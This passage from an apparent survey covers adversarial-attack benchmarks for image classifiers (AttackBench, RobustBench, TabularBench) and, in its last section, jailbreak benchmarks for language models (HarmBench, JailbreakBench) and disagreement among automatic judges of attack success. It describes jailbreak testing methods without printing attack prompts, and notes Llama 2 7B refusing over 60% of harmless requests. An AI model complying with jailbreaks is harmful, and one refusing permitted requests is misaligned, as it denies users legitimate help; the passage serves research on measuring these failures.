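The team ran the attacks on five CIFAR-10 networks, one undefended and four defended, using the whole test set. One defence, k-Winners-Take-All, makes gradients useless by design. For ImageNet, they used four networks and 5,000 photographs, and dropped some of the attacks that had done badly on CIFAR-10. They report 815 configurations in total, but their itemised counts of 510 for CIFAR-10 and 140 for ImageNet add up to 650.

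Every attack was limited to 2,000 queries per image. A query is either a forward pass, in which the network computes its answer, or a backward pass, in which the software computes a gradient. A typical attack needs one of each per step, so the limit allows 1,000 steps. The team left the attacks' code unchanged and wrapped each network in software that counted the queries. Once an attack reached the limit, the wrapper returned the correct label and a gradient of zero, so the attack could keep running without crashing but made no further progress.

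They also kept the default settings because tuning could favour one attack over another. The main exception was the Carlini-Wagner attack, an older method whose usual default of 10,000 steps would have exceeded the budget.

Some attacks look for the smallest change that fools the network. Others, including PGD and APGD (the self-adjusting PGD from AutoAttack), need the allowed size of the change, ε, to be set in advance. To compare the two kinds, the team ran the fixed-ε attacks inside a search that doubles ε when the attack fails and halves it when the attack succeeds. Once the search has found one size that works and one that doesn't, it tests sizes between them. The search has ten rounds, which share the 2,000 queries.

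The benchmark then draws a curve of the network's accuracy against the size of the change. The curve starts at the accuracy on unaltered images and falls as the permitted change grows. A better attack makes it fall sooner, which leaves less area under it. The optimality score is

$$\xi = \frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A^{*}}$$

Here ρ is the accuracy on unaltered images, and A is the area under the curve for the attack being scored. A* is the area for the best known attack, a composite that takes, for each image, the smallest successful change found by any tested attack. The largest change considered, ε₀, is the size at which the composite has fooled the network on every image. An attack that never works scores 0, because its curve stays flat at ρ and its area is ρε₀, while an attack that matches the composite scores 1.

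If ρ is 0.9, ε₀ is 1, and the areas are 0.5 for the attack and 0.4 for the composite, the score is (0.9 − 0.5) / (0.9 − 0.4), or 0.8. This means the attack reduced the area by 80% as much as the composite did. The score depends on which attacks are in the pool, so adding a strong one can lower the scores of the others. The team averages the score over the networks and usually reports it as a percentage.

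### How far the versions differ

FGSM, the simplest attack, gave the most consistent results. Under ℓ∞, the five libraries that offer it had identical scores on each of three defended networks in the per-model tables (84.1%, 62.1% and 51.8%). This is unsurprising, since a one-step attack leaves programmers few choices.

PGD has a step size, a number of steps and a starting point, and its versions differ much more. The table shows their scores under ℓ2 on two of the CIFAR-10 networks. Every version listed fooled the network on at least 99.9% of images, so the scores differ because some versions needed larger changes to the images.

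| Library | Undefended network | Network with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| ART | 96.1% | 93.3% |
| TorchAttacks | 93.9% | 94.9% |
| Foolbox | 93.6% | 86.4% |
| AdvLib | 78.5% | 29.4% |

With these settings, the second network would have seemed far more robust to a tester who ran only AdvLib's PGD than to one who ran ART's, although both could truthfully write "PGD" in a paper.

Under ℓ1 on CIFAR-10, the original APGD code scored 90.9% and ART's version about 26%. Cinà and colleagues read the code and traced the difference to the number of random starting points, which is five by default in ART and one in the original. The search for the smallest change that works has ten rounds of about 200 queries each. An attack that starts five times in every round could, at worst, use up all 2,000 queries in the first two rounds. The ℓ1 search begins at a size of 10, so if it stops early, the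 benchmark may record a change near that size even when a much smaller one would have worked. ART's APGD still fooled the networks on 98.8% of images, which fits this explanation.

The low score therefore doesn't show that ART's code is wrong. Most papers use APGD at a single fixed ε, where extra starting points give the attack more chances to succeed and should make it stronger, though slower.

Two versions of APGD that do well on CIFAR-10 differed widely on ImageNet. AdvLib's version scored 95.9% under ℓ2 and 97% under ℓ∞, while the original scored 36.2% and 39.1%. The team noticed that AdvLib uses the difference of logits ratio as its default loss, while the original uses cross-entropy. The choice of loss could matter a great deal on very confident networks, but it is probably not the whole explanation, because the two versions score within about three points of each other on four of the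 five CIFAR-10 networks under ℓ2. A table in the first version of the paper also lists the two as performing about equally on ImageNet under ℓ2, which contradicts the paper's text.

Some implementations use more queries than they need. The original code for FAB, an attack that looks for the smallest adversarial change, needs the gradient of the difference between two class scores. It computes a gradient for each score and subtracts them, which takes two backward passes. Subtracting the scores first would give the same result in one pass. ART's version of the Carlini-Wagner attack also computes the two gradients separately. The extra passes make both attacks slower, and under a fixed computation budget the attacks also take fewer steps.

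Comparing several implementations also helps to show whether an attack performs poorly because of its method or its code. Against the k-Winners-Take-All defence under ℓ∞, FAB scored 0.8% in its inventors' version and 0.6% in AdvLib's. On two other defended networks, both versions scored above 95%. Since both fail against the same defence, the likely cause is the method, which relies on gradients that this defence disrupts. If only one version had failed, its code would have been the first thing to check.

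### How the set-up shapes the ranking

AttackBench ranks packages with their default settings under a single budget. This is useful because many people run the defaults. But a default that is sensible for its usual purpose can still waste queries in this search, as ART's five starting points do. A different budget could also change the ranking, since a larger one would help slow, thorough attacks and a smaller one would help those that stop early.

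The team also had an interest in the outcome, because its members had invented four of the attacks in the comparison (σ-zero, DDN, FMN and ALMA) and written the AdvLib library. The published ranking has eight first places, one for each norm on each dataset. σ-zero ranked first on both datasets under ℓ0, and DDN did so under ℓ2, although it tied with APGD at 92.9% on CIFAR-10. Attacks by other researchers ranked first in the remaining four cases. AdvLib's versions appear in 31 of the 40 top-five entries, while ART, CleverHans, TorchAttacks and DeepRobust appear in none.

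The team published bad results for their own library, including the PGD scores above, so it would be unfair to conclude that they rigged the comparison. On one defended network under ℓ∞, AdvLib's Carlini-Wagner attack scored 0.6%, while ART's scored 61.7%. Still, the team chose the budget and the rival attacks. The budget matches the 1,000 steps common in earlier work, and one of the papers they cite for that convention is Rony's own. An attack developed for 1,000 steps should do well in a 1,000-step test. σ-zero's lead is probably too large to explain this way (98.4% on CIFAR-10, against 80.2% for the best attack from outside the team), but only six implementations were compared under ℓ0. DDN's lead on ImageNet was only half a point, which a slightly different set-up might reverse.

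A few entries in the per-model tables do not fit the scoring formula. Against the undefended CIFAR-10 network under ℓ2, TorchAttacks' APGD made one forward pass and no backward passes. It succeeded on 5.2% of images, presumably those the network already misclassified. An attack that has done nothing should score 0, but its listed score is 66.2%, well above that of FGSM, which fooled the same network on more than 98% of images. The team may have treated failed runs differently, or the score may be a mistake. Either way, the scores of attacks that rarely succeed are hard to interpret. The per-model scores quoted earlier all come from versions that succeeded on nearly every image.

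Cinà and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark's openness creates another risk. The networks and test images are public, so someone could tune an attack to them or even write the answers into its code. Contributors can also add an attack to the ranking by sending in a file of results. The team suggests a hidden test on different images to catch cheating.

### Crashes and silent failures

The first version of the AttackBench paper lists five coding errors:

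- The original code for BB, an attack that starts from a misclassified image and moves back towards the original, crashes when its starting images fail to fool the model.
- TorchAttacks' DeepFool, an early smallest-change attack, crashes on a batch of images if one of them has a label equal to the number of classes.
- TorchAttacks' FAB crashes under ℓ1 because a function covers only ℓ2 and ℓ∞.
- ART's JSMA can only aim at a chosen wrong label and has no option for causing any error at all.
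- Foolbox's FMN crashes under ℓ0 when it tries to move the altered image back into the permitted range.

The JSMA entry is a missing feature, and the other four are crashes. Crashes waste people's time but are unlikely to put a false number into a paper, because the user can see that something has gone wrong. An attack that finishes with a plausible but low success rate is much more dangerous. DEEPSEC's FGSM did this, as did the custom PGD with raw gradients that Tramèr's team found in one of the thirteen defences they studied.

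In *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2022), Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues studied how to detect and repair attacks that fail without any such warning. Carlini and several of the people who later built AttackBench also worked on the paper. The team found that some implementations return the image from the last step of the attack instead of the best one. Suppose an attack runs for 100 steps and fools the network at step 40, but by step 100 the network classifies the image correctly again. The software then reports a failure, and the tester counts the image as robust even though the attack had succeeded.

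AttackBench's wrapper saves the best image produced during an attack, even if the library itself returns the last one. This is fair for comparing search methods, but it hides the library's fault. A library that returns the last image would do worse in a researcher's own experiment than on AttackBench.

### How faults spread and how people find them

A fault in a library's attack code can spread further than a fault in one group's private code, because other libraries may borrow the code, as secml does from CleverHans. On their project page, Cinà and colleagues say that incorrect evaluations "might have impacted and inflated results in published work". That is plausible, but AttackBench measures attacks and doesn't recalculate any paper's results, so it can't be used to work out how many papers were affected or by how much. Its scores also average over all perturbation sizes, whereas most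 papers report accuracy at one ε, where two implementations of an attack may differ by more or less than their average scores do.

DEEPSEC shows the effect on a paper's conclusions more directly, but it used its own implementations of the attacks instead of a library. Avoiding shared code didn't prevent errors, and comparing these implementations with CleverHans would have exposed at least the weak JSMA. A widely used library is probably safer than a new rewrite because more people have had the chance to notice strange results, although its mistakes do more harm until they are fixed.

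In both cases, outsiders could find the faults because the code was public. Carlini ran DEEPSEC's attack on DEEPSEC's model, which ruled out model differences as the cause of the gap, and posted his FGSM result in the project's public repository. Cinà's team found in ART's code that its APGD used five starting points; from scores alone, they would have known only that one version did worse.

Trebiani, Cinà and colleagues have made the framework available as a package, *AttackBenchLib*, so others can repeat the comparison with their own attacks and models. Cinà and his co-authors also advise testing a proposed defence with attacks other than the usual ones. Running a second library's version of the same attack would take little extra work, and a large difference between the two results would be a reason to inspect the code before publishing either.

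Repairing a library helps people who install the new version, but published scores stay the same until someone reruns the experiments. To know which experiments to rerun, that person needs to know which library and version each paper used. The Foolbox team's request that users report the version number is important for this reason.

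## Public leaderboards as a record of progress

A leaderboard lists many groups' scores from the same test in one table, so it is an obvious place to look for progress. The main one for image classifiers is RobustBench, which researchers from Tübingen, Lausanne and Princeton opened in 2020. On its best-known table, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rises from 44% for a model published in 2018 to almost 74% for one published in 2024. The table also has enough detail for readers to work out roughly where the gains came from.

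### From submission to ranking

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) explains why earlier attempts to track progress fell short. Two NeurIPS competitions had deadlines, so they recorded the best defences of 2017 and 2018 but nothing later. The RobustML site collected published claims and outsiders' attempts to refute them, but it ran no attacks of its own and too few outsiders contributed. The RobustBench team therefore decided to run a standard attack on every entry and supplement it with outsiders' attacks.

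Each table has a fixed threat model. On CIFAR-10 the attacker may change any pixel value by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps, and on ImageNet by up to 4. A separate CIFAR-10 table limits the ℓ2 distance to 0.5. The attacker always has white-box access.

RobustBench excludes some kinds of model because no standard attack tests them reliably:

- Models with zero gradients, such as those that round their input. A tester has to design a substitute gradient for each one. The team knew of no competitive defence that relied on this alone.
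- Models that use randomness to classify. Their answer for one image can change from run to run, which alters what robust accuracy means, and averaging over many runs doesn't always rescue the attack.
- Models that solve an optimisation problem for each image before answering. Computing a gradient through that loop is very difficult or very expensive.

To submit a defence, a group opens a request in the project's public repository, links to a public paper and sends the trained model, which can stay private. The RobustBench team then runs AutoAttack, the package of four attacks, on the model. A group can also temporarily post its own AutoAttack score, but the entry is labelled "unverified" and the team may delete it if the group never sends the model.

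AutoAttack also prints a warning if Square Attack, the only one of its four attacks that uses no gradients, lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond what the other three achieved. In that case the gradients are probably misleading and the result looks doubtful. The idea came from testing k-Winners-Take-All, a defence that makes gradients useless, where Square Attack lowered accuracy by more than ten additional points. The team then ran Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one, and accuracy dropped from 18.5% to 7.4%.

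Anyone may submit a better attack, so the table has one column for accuracy under AutoAttack and another for the lowest accuracy under any attack so far. The lower figure determines the rank.

The project also runs a model zoo, a collection of trained models that users can load with two lines of code. Researchers had often released their models already, but the models differed in how they scaled the input and in small details of the network, so getting several to run side by side took time. By the paper's 2021 revision, the zoo held more than 80 models.

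### The CIFAR-10 record

The April 2026 copy of RobustBench's main table, for CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ attacks with ε = 8/255, contains 98 defended models. The table below lists the best entry from each year, using the lowest accuracy measured under any attack and RobustBench's publication dates. The last column covers models trained only on CIFAR-10's own images.

| Year | Best robust accuracy | Network | Added training images | Best without added images |
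|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.0% | WRN-34-10 | none | 44.0% |
| 2019 | 59.5% | WRN-28-10 | outside data | 53.1% |
| 2020 | 65.9% | WRN-70-16 | outside data | 57.1% |
| 2021 | 66.6% | WRN-70-16 | outside data | 57.7% |
| 2022 | 65.8% | WRN-A4 | outside data | 58.0% |
| 2023 | 71.1% | RaWRN-70-16 | 50 million generated | no entry |
| 2024 | 73.7% | WRN-94-16 | 300 million generated | 58.1% |

WRN stands for Wide ResNet, a common network design. In a name such as WRN-34-10, the first number is the depth in layers and the second is the width. The number of parameters is roughly proportional to the depth times the square of the width, so a WRN-70-16 is about five times as large as a WRN-34-10, and a WRN-94-16 is about seven times as large.

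In the four years after 2020, the record for models trained only on the original training images (last column) rose by about one point, while the overall record rose by almost eight.

The total rise of 29.7 points splits into three parts. The 2018 entry, by Mądry's group, used a WRN-34-10 without added images. By 2022, the best entry with the same network and the same images had reached 58.0%, a gain of 14 points from better training methods, most of which had arrived by 2020. In 2024, a smaller network, a WRN-28-10, reached 67.7% with 20 million generated images, adding 9.7 points. The last 6 points came with much larger networks and up to 300 million generated images.

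This breakdown is approximate. Methods kept improving while the data grew, so some of the second and third parts belongs to the first. RobustBench also has no column for training time. A model that trains on more images may train for longer, and generating 300 million images takes computation too, so computation probably contributes to the second part as well as the third.

Comparisons are cleaner between entries from a single team. In 2021, Gowal and colleagues submitted networks of three sizes, each trained with 100 million generated images. The smallest, a PreActResNet-18, scored 58.5%, the WRN-28-10 scored 63.4% and the WRN-70-16 scored 66.1%, so using a larger network raised the score by up to 7.6 points. A year earlier, the same group had trained a WRN-70-16 with and without outside data, and the data raised the score by 8.7 points (65.9% against 57.1%).

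Scores sometimes rose without more images, though. Wang and colleagues reached 70.7% in 2023 with the same WRN-70-16 design and 50 million generated images, half as many as Gowal's team had used. Their paper's title credits better diffusion models, which generated the images. That is plausible because their WRN-28-10 also beat Gowal's by 3.9 points with a fifth of the images, but longer training could explain part of the difference.

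Accuracy on unaltered images improved along with robustness, from 87.1% for the 2018 entry to 93.7% for the 2024 leader. An undefended network in the same table gets 94.8%.

### Which gains reused earlier work

RobustBench's notes list the starting weights for three entries that build on another group's trained model. Each entry scored clearly higher than the original model under AutoAttack, but the improvement disappeared under a more suitable attack.

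| Entry | Starting model's score | AutoAttack | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Neural ODE (2021) | 66.6% | 71.3% | 64.2% |
| MeanSparse on RaWRN-70-16 (2024) | 71.1% | 72.1% | 68.9% |
| MeanSparse on WRN-94-16 (2024) | 73.7% | 75.3% | 73.1% |

Stable Neural ODE adds a block to the network that behaves like a differential equation. The successful attack generated adversarial images using the original public network, then ran them through the modified one. MeanSparse adds an operation that suppresses small variations in the network's internal signals. The attack that lowered its scores used BPDA, the substitute-gradient method from the 2018 re-tests.

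Public weights let these groups aim for a record without paying to train a large network. For Stable Neural ODE, the same weights also let a tester disprove the record cheaply. The correction came quickly after the paper appeared at NeurIPS in December 2021. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, has a copy of the *RobustBench* README that contains nothing newer than February 2022 and already lists the lower score.

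In 2019 Carmon and colleagues assembled a set of additional training images and used it to train a model that led the leaderboard. Croce and colleagues report that entries using outside data often use this set, so the leaders of 2020 and 2021 probably owed several points to it. RobustBench doesn't record which entries reused another group's code. Its team noted in their paper that the best models were still variants of PGD adversarial training with refinements such as extra data and early stopping. Researchers can adopt such refinements just by reading a paper, so the leaderboard can't be used to separate the effect of published code from the effect of published papers.

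### Research that used the collection

The RobustBench team used the zoo to look for patterns across models from many groups. They studied calibration, which is how closely a network's confidence matches how often it is right. Most of the ℓ∞-robust models were underconfident. Their confidence differed from their actual accuracy by 21 percentage points on average and 70 in the worst case, compared with 4 for an undefended network. Simply rescaling the confidence removed most of the difference. The team also found that adversarial images transfer poorly from robust networks to ordinary ones. Someone who had trained only two or three robust networks could have noticed either effect, but might have attributed it to those particular networks.

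The model zoo was also intended for testing new attacks. Researchers had usually tested attacks on two well-known defences, and some attacks may have become tuned to those. On the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry's group had invited the public to attack, the best and second-best attacks differed by only 0.03 points, which is a poor basis for choosing between them. Croce and colleagues cite four papers that had already used the zoo's networks to test new attacks.

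*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) used RobustBench's records to measure how much accuracy on unaltered images models lose when they are made robust. It compared all 186 adversarially trained models from four RobustBench tables with undefended networks. On the main CIFAR-10 table, the robust models were 7.6 points less accurate than undefended networks of the same or a similar design. Only 41 of the 98 models had an exact match, and for those the gap was 7.9 points. The comparison was possible two years after the newest entry because the scores were still public and in one format.

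Bunzel's paper also shows how such records can be misread. It names MeanSparse as the most robust model, with 75.28%, but that is the AutoAttack figure. The column beside it lists 73.10%, which moved the model down to second place.

### Ordinary corruptions and tables of data

RobustBench also ranks models on ordinary corruptions, using ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and Dietterich's 2019 set of corrupted photographs. The score is a plain average with no attacker involved, so a better attack can't overturn it later.

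A bug in a leaderboard's code can still make its ranking wrong. According to the README in Ecosyste.ms' later copy, the team fixed one in May 2022. The code had been enlarging and cropping ImageNet-C images that were already the right size, and removing that step swapped the top two models. Until then, everyone who relied on the ranking had the wrong leader, but the problem was discussed in a public issue and one fix corrected every entry.

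In the same month the team added a second set of corruptions, 3D Common Corruptions, which uses the geometry of a scene to make effects such as fog more realistic. They did so partly because existing models might have overfitted to ImageNet-C. Its creators had asked people not to train on the test corruptions, but researchers can follow that rule and still overfit by testing many ideas on them and keeping the one that scores best. The second set can show whether a model's gains carry over to other corruptions, although RobustBench continued to sort the table by ImageNet-C.

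In *Tabular Bench*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) tried to apply the leaderboard format to tabular data, the rows and columns that banks and hospitals use. Their benchmark, TabularBench, has five datasets, a model zoo and a leaderboard with over 200 evaluations. The datasets cover botnet traffic, credit scoring, malware, phishing addresses and survival in intensive care. They were the only public, real-world datasets the researchers found with known relationships between the columns.

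Tabular data differs from images mainly in the relationships between its columns. An attacker can change any pixel and still have a picture, but a loan application whose monthly payment doesn't match its amount and interest rate is obviously false, and the bank's software may reject it. The attack in TabularBench therefore combines a gradient method that penalises impossible rows with a genetic algorithm that generates altered rows and keeps those that fool the model, change little and break few rules. When the team ignored these rules, the results were a poor guide to which models were robust.

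Adversarial training worked very well for some models. It raised one credit-scoring network's accuracy from 69.5% to 73.9% on unaltered data and from 7.9% to 70.3% under attack. But it reduced another type of network's accuracy on the same unaltered data from 67.4% to zero. A method that leads the image leaderboards can fail completely on other kinds of data, and a benchmark for each kind is a good way to detect such failures.

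Unlike RobustBench, TabularBench launched with models that its own team had trained, using defences adapted from image research. Its launch results therefore come from one large experiment and don't show progress over time. Simonetto and colleagues suspect that research on tabular attacks lags behind partly because it had no standard benchmark. If they are right, the research should have sped up after TabularBench launched in 2024, but the launch paper came too early to show whether it did.

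### Do the scores hold up?

When every entry faces the same known attack, researchers can tune their defences to it, perhaps without meaning to. To address this, RobustBench also publishes results from other attacks, which now allow a partial check. In the April 2026 table, these additional attacks have lowered 16 of the 98 AutoAttack scores. Eleven of the reductions are at most 0.13 points and come from developers who ran one more attack on their own models. The other five range from 0.4 to 11.1 points and affect k-Winners-Take-All, Stable Neural ODE, both MeanSparse models and MixedNUTS, which blends a robust network with an ordinary one.

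All five defenses add an unusual component to a standard network, and a fixed set of attacks would be expected to fail on such designs. AutoAttack gave a warning only for k-Winners-Take-All and Stable Neural ODE. It gave none for MeanSparse, whose apparent gains were false, so the absence of a warning is weak evidence that a score is right.

Scores for plain adversarial training look much more stable. RobustBench's table from late 2020 had about 45 defended models, and k-Winners-Take-All is the only one whose score has since fallen noticeably. This is encouraging, but the table doesn't record failed attacks, so an unchanged score may mean that many people tried and failed to lower it or that nobody tried. Mądry's network has had plenty of attention, but a model in the middle of the table may have had none.

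Some attacks are stronger than AutoAttack. Talluri cites one, Margin Decomposition, that did better on 16 of 20 defences. He doesn't give the size of the difference, though, and a difference of a few hundredths of a point would rarely change a ranking.

Another complaint is that the threat model is too narrow. Real attackers have no reason to respect a limit of 8 brightness steps, and a model can be good at this one test and bad at others. In an example from the project's own README, an undefended network classified 74.4% of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images correctly under the heaviest fog, while three adversarially trained networks scored 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0%. According to the README, adversarial training does help on average across all the corruptions, so fog is an unfavourable case.

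Talluri also summarises MultiRobustBench, a benchmark that tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. When the attacker could choose the worst combination of attack and strength for each model, accuracy fell below random guessing. This result depends heavily on how strong the attacks were allowed to be, since any model fails if the attacker can change the input enough. Using his own tool, Talluri tested leading models under several measures of change and found a gap of 23.5 points between average and worst-case robustness. That figure needs independent confirmation.

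RobustBench doesn't test its CIFAR-10 entries at a larger ε, but results for a small network, a PreActResNet-18, give some idea of what to expect. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that with PGD training, the network's accuracy under AutoAttack was 47.0% at 8 steps, 33.3% at 12, 22.3% at 16 and 11.5% at 32, where it was close to the 10% expected from guessing. The leading models' accuracy may decline more slowly, and their order might change, but the leaderboard doesn't have the data to show whether either happens.

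Croce and colleagues concede most of this. They call robustness to small changes necessary but not sufficient, and say that a good score doesn't guarantee safety in real use. Still, a narrow test that gives reliable numbers is more useful for comparing training methods than a broad one with unreliable numbers. A company choosing a model for a product would need other tests as well.

RobustBench's exclusion of unusual defences has a similar justification. The team admits that it may bias the leaderboard, and has promised to lift the restrictions if reliable standard tests appear. Until then, a good idea that relies on randomness could go unnoticed. However, one excluded family, diffusion purification, has since done badly. These defences clean each image with a generative model that uses random noise. Talluri cites work by Kassis and colleagues in which their robustness collapsed once testers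 computed the gradients correctly and sampled enough random draws. If RobustBench had ranked these defences with a standard attack, it would probably have published inflated scores.

### When the entries stopped

RobustBench's April 2026 table lists 98 models, none dated after 2024. Bunzel's July 2026 paper gives the same total and final year. Ecosyste.ms records the last change to the code on 31 March 2025, but it last checked the repository that August, so it would have missed anything later. RobustBench most likely accepted its last CIFAR-10 entry by the spring of 2025, though the exact date is uncertain.

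Interest hadn't disappeared by then. Of the twelve issues opened in the year to August 2025, five carried the tag for adding a new model. The benchmark also isn't saturated, in the sense that the leading scores can still rise substantially. The best model gets 93.7% of unaltered images right and 73.7% under attack, so an attacker can still fool it on a fifth of all the images.

Progress may have slowed because new records require too much computing. A group that wants to beat the 2024 record with the same method needs a very large network and hundreds of millions of generated images. Adding a component to someone else's network takes less computing, but that method has produced false records. Researchers may also have moved to language models, or the maintainers may have had less time. More than one of these explanations could be true, and the public record gives no reason to favour any of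 them.

### What the trend can say about sharing

Most of the rise on the leaderboard came before RobustBench opened, so the leaderboard did not cause it. The repository dates from June 2020 and the paper from that October, when Gowal's group posted its 65.9% model. Almost 22 of the 29.7 points had been gained by then, and the RobustBench team filled in this earlier history by testing older models. Fewer than 8 points came afterwards, but that doesn't prove that the leaderboard slowed progress or failed to help, because each further point is probably harder to gain than the one before.

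Other kinds of sharing were already common before 2020 and may well have contributed to the early gains. Carmon's images are the best-documented case. But every group in the table could use public code, data and models, so the table can't show how much that access helped. It also leaves out groups that tried an idea, got a poor score and never submitted it.

The case for RobustBench as a way to measure progress is much stronger. Without a common test, Stable Neural ODE's 71.3% would have looked like an improvement of almost five points in 2021, and the next group might have spent a year building on it. Because the models were available and one team tested them all, readers can also see that from around 2020, better methods added little unless they came with more data. Researchers had no reason to point this out in their own papers, since each paper reported an improvement.

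## Open tools for testing language models and agents, and who runs them

RobustBench can rank image classifiers because every test photograph has one correct label. For a language model, nobody can list in advance every reply that would count as a failure, so testers use a judge, a program that classifies each reply by whether the model did something it should have refused to do. The usual score is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that the judge marks as successful. Changing the judge can change this score even if the model and the attack stay the same.

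The model may also change. Many language models run on their owners' computers, and outsiders can reach them only through an interface. If the owner updates the model or adds a filter, the same prompts may give different results a month later, and outsiders can't rerun the old version. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of judges, excludes company-hosted models partly for this reason and partly because sending them harmful material often led to suspended accounts.

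### One model, two failure rates

Suppose a model receives 100 harmful requests. It refuses 60, answers 10 in full, and gives partial help with warnings on the other 30. A judge that counts only full answers as failures gives a failure rate of 10%, while one that also counts partial help gives 40%. Both judges work as intended but define failure differently. They agree on 70 of the 100 replies, so a paper that reports only their agreement could make their results seem more consistent than they are.

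Real judges can differ by more than this. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) had eight language models judge the same replies from two other models, which had each answered 900 attack prompts. All eight followed the same written instructions and labelled each reply as a refusal, an evasion, compliance or gibberish. For Qwen2.5-7B, the resulting compliance rates ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%. For Gemma 3 12B, one judge labelled no replies as compliance and another labelled 179.

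The judge that found no compliant replies was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that researchers can run cheaply on their own hardware. It labelled the compliant replies as evasions or refusals, but still agreed with the study's reference judge on 78% of all replies because most were plain refusals. Bin Safi suspects that small judges go by the style of a reply, such as a disclaimer at the top, and miss the harmful content underneath, but did not test this directly. Without the three smallest judges, the highest compliance rate was two to three times the lowest, instead of more than twenty times. Four human annotators labelled a small sample using slightly different categories, and their labels put compliance at 27% and 28% for the two models, so the larger judges may have missed some cases too.

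This is one independent researcher's preprint, but other recent work is consistent with it. *MultiBreak* (2026) reports that two newly released judges gave success rates about 30% apart on the same two models. *ShallowDefend* (2026) reports only moderate correlation between judges' verdicts on individual replies. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that performance also varies by subject, with judges recognising violent content fairly well but doing badly on advice in regulated fields such as finance.

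Judges don't always disagree this much. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) compared GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 as judges of about 3,150 replies in ten languages. The per-language results add up to 417 replies marked unsafe by GPT-4o (about 13%) and 478 by Claude (about 15%). The two may have disagreed about which replies were unsafe, but a reader would have drawn much the same conclusion from either judge's overall rate.

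### HarmBench

By early 2024, research groups were using at least nine different set-ups to measure attacks on language models, and their comparisons rarely covered the same attacks. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, proposed a common one. They define the attack success rate as

$$\mathrm{ASR}(y,g,f)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\left(f_T(x_i),\,y\right)$$

Here y is a harmful behaviour, g is the attack, and the xᵢ are the N prompts it produces. The model f replies to each prompt, and the software cuts the reply off after T tokens (words or pieces of words). The judge c returns 1 if the reply shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't.

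HarmBench sets the number of tokens the tested model generates in each reply at 512. Earlier papers had mostly not standardised this number. Mazeika's team found that changing it could move the attack success rate by up to 30% under the simple text-matching judges then in use, because a longer reply gives the model more room to start or stop complying.

The benchmark has 510 harmful behaviours. Of these, 200 are direct requests, 100 come with a passage of background text, 100 ask for copyrighted material and 110 include an image. The team set aside 100 behaviours for developing methods and asked researchers not to tune anything on the other 410. The team trained a version of Llama 2 13B to judge replies for most behaviours. For copyright, a program checks whether the reply contains the protected text. Except in the copyright tests, a reply counts as a failure if it is a clear attempt at the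 harmful behaviour, even a poor one, so that a model isn't rated safe just because it is incompetent.

Mazeika and colleagues ran 18 attack methods from 12 papers against 33 models. Every attack had a low success rate on at least one model, and every model did badly against at least one attack. Larger models were no more robust than smaller ones from the same family, and on the copyright tests the largest models failed more often, probably because small ones can't recite the text. Robustness differed widely between families, which suggests that training methods and data matter more than size. These patterns would have been very hard to find by comparing the earlier papers.

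### JailbreakBench

Several of RobustBench's developers also worked on JailbreakBench, and they reused the RobustBench website code for the new leaderboard. In *JailbreakBench*, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) wanted above all to publish the evidence behind each score. Their repository stores the attack prompts, the model's replies, the judge's verdicts and the number of queries each attack needed. The HarmBench team had released its own attack prompts in February 2024. Stored replies are especially useful when the tested model can change, because another researcher can apply a better judge to them years later without needing the old model.

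The benchmark has 100 harmful behaviours in ten categories. Slightly over half are new, and the rest come from HarmBench, a related competition and AdvBench, an older collection. Each harmful behaviour has a harmless counterpart on the same topic, because a model that refuses everything would otherwise get a perfect score. For example, three of the four attacks in the launch paper succeeded against Llama 2 7B on at most 3% of the harmful behaviours, but the model also refused more than 60% of the harmless requests. The fourth attack succeeded on 90% of the harmful behaviours.

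The team compared six judges on 300 prompts and replies, using the majority vote of three experts as the correct answer. A false positive is a harmless reply that the judge labels harmful, and a false negative is a harmful reply that it labels harmless.

| Judge | Agreement with experts | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching of set phrases | 56.0% | 64.2% | 9.1% |
| Llama Guard | 72.0% | 9.0% | 60.9% |
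| HarmBench's judge | 78.3% | 26.8% | 12.7% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 87.7% | 13.2% | 10.9% |
| GPT-4 | 90.3% | 10.0% | 9.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 90.7% | 11.6% | 5.5% |

Chao and colleagues chose Llama 3 70B as their judge. GPT-4 did about as well, but OpenAI could change it at any time, whereas anyone can keep a copy of Llama. HarmBench's judge made many of its errors on 100 harmless examples that look dangerous. Mazeika's group had found that same judge to be the best available when tested on their own labelled replies, so a judge's ranking also depends on the test set.

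HarmBench and JailbreakBench still don't produce comparable numbers. They use different judges and different behaviours, and JailbreakBench cuts replies off at 150 tokens by default, less than a third of HarmBench's limit. JailbreakBench also doesn't standardise attack code, because its makers expect that a good attack will need to be adapted to each defence. Its first results for defences reused prompts that had worked on the undefended models, so, as the team points out, they give only a lower bound on how often a determined attacker would succeed.

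### What later work found wrong

The most serious criticism is that automatic judges wrongly mark replies as harmful when models are under attack. *A Coin Flip for Safety* began with 100 of HarmBench's behaviours, attacked four models, and had people label 6,642 replies that an automatic judge called StrongREJECT had marked as harmful. The labellers agreed with the judge in only 1,437 cases, about 22%. (The paper prints 78% beside that count, apparently by mistake.) The team then tried four other judges, including HarmBench's, on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies. The judges' average accuracy was 57% according to the text and 53% according to a caption, compared with 50% for guessing.

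That result is less bad for everyday use than it sounds, because the team excluded every reply that StrongREJECT had rated safe, and most of those were easy refusals. But published success rates count the flagged replies, so mistakes among them matter most.

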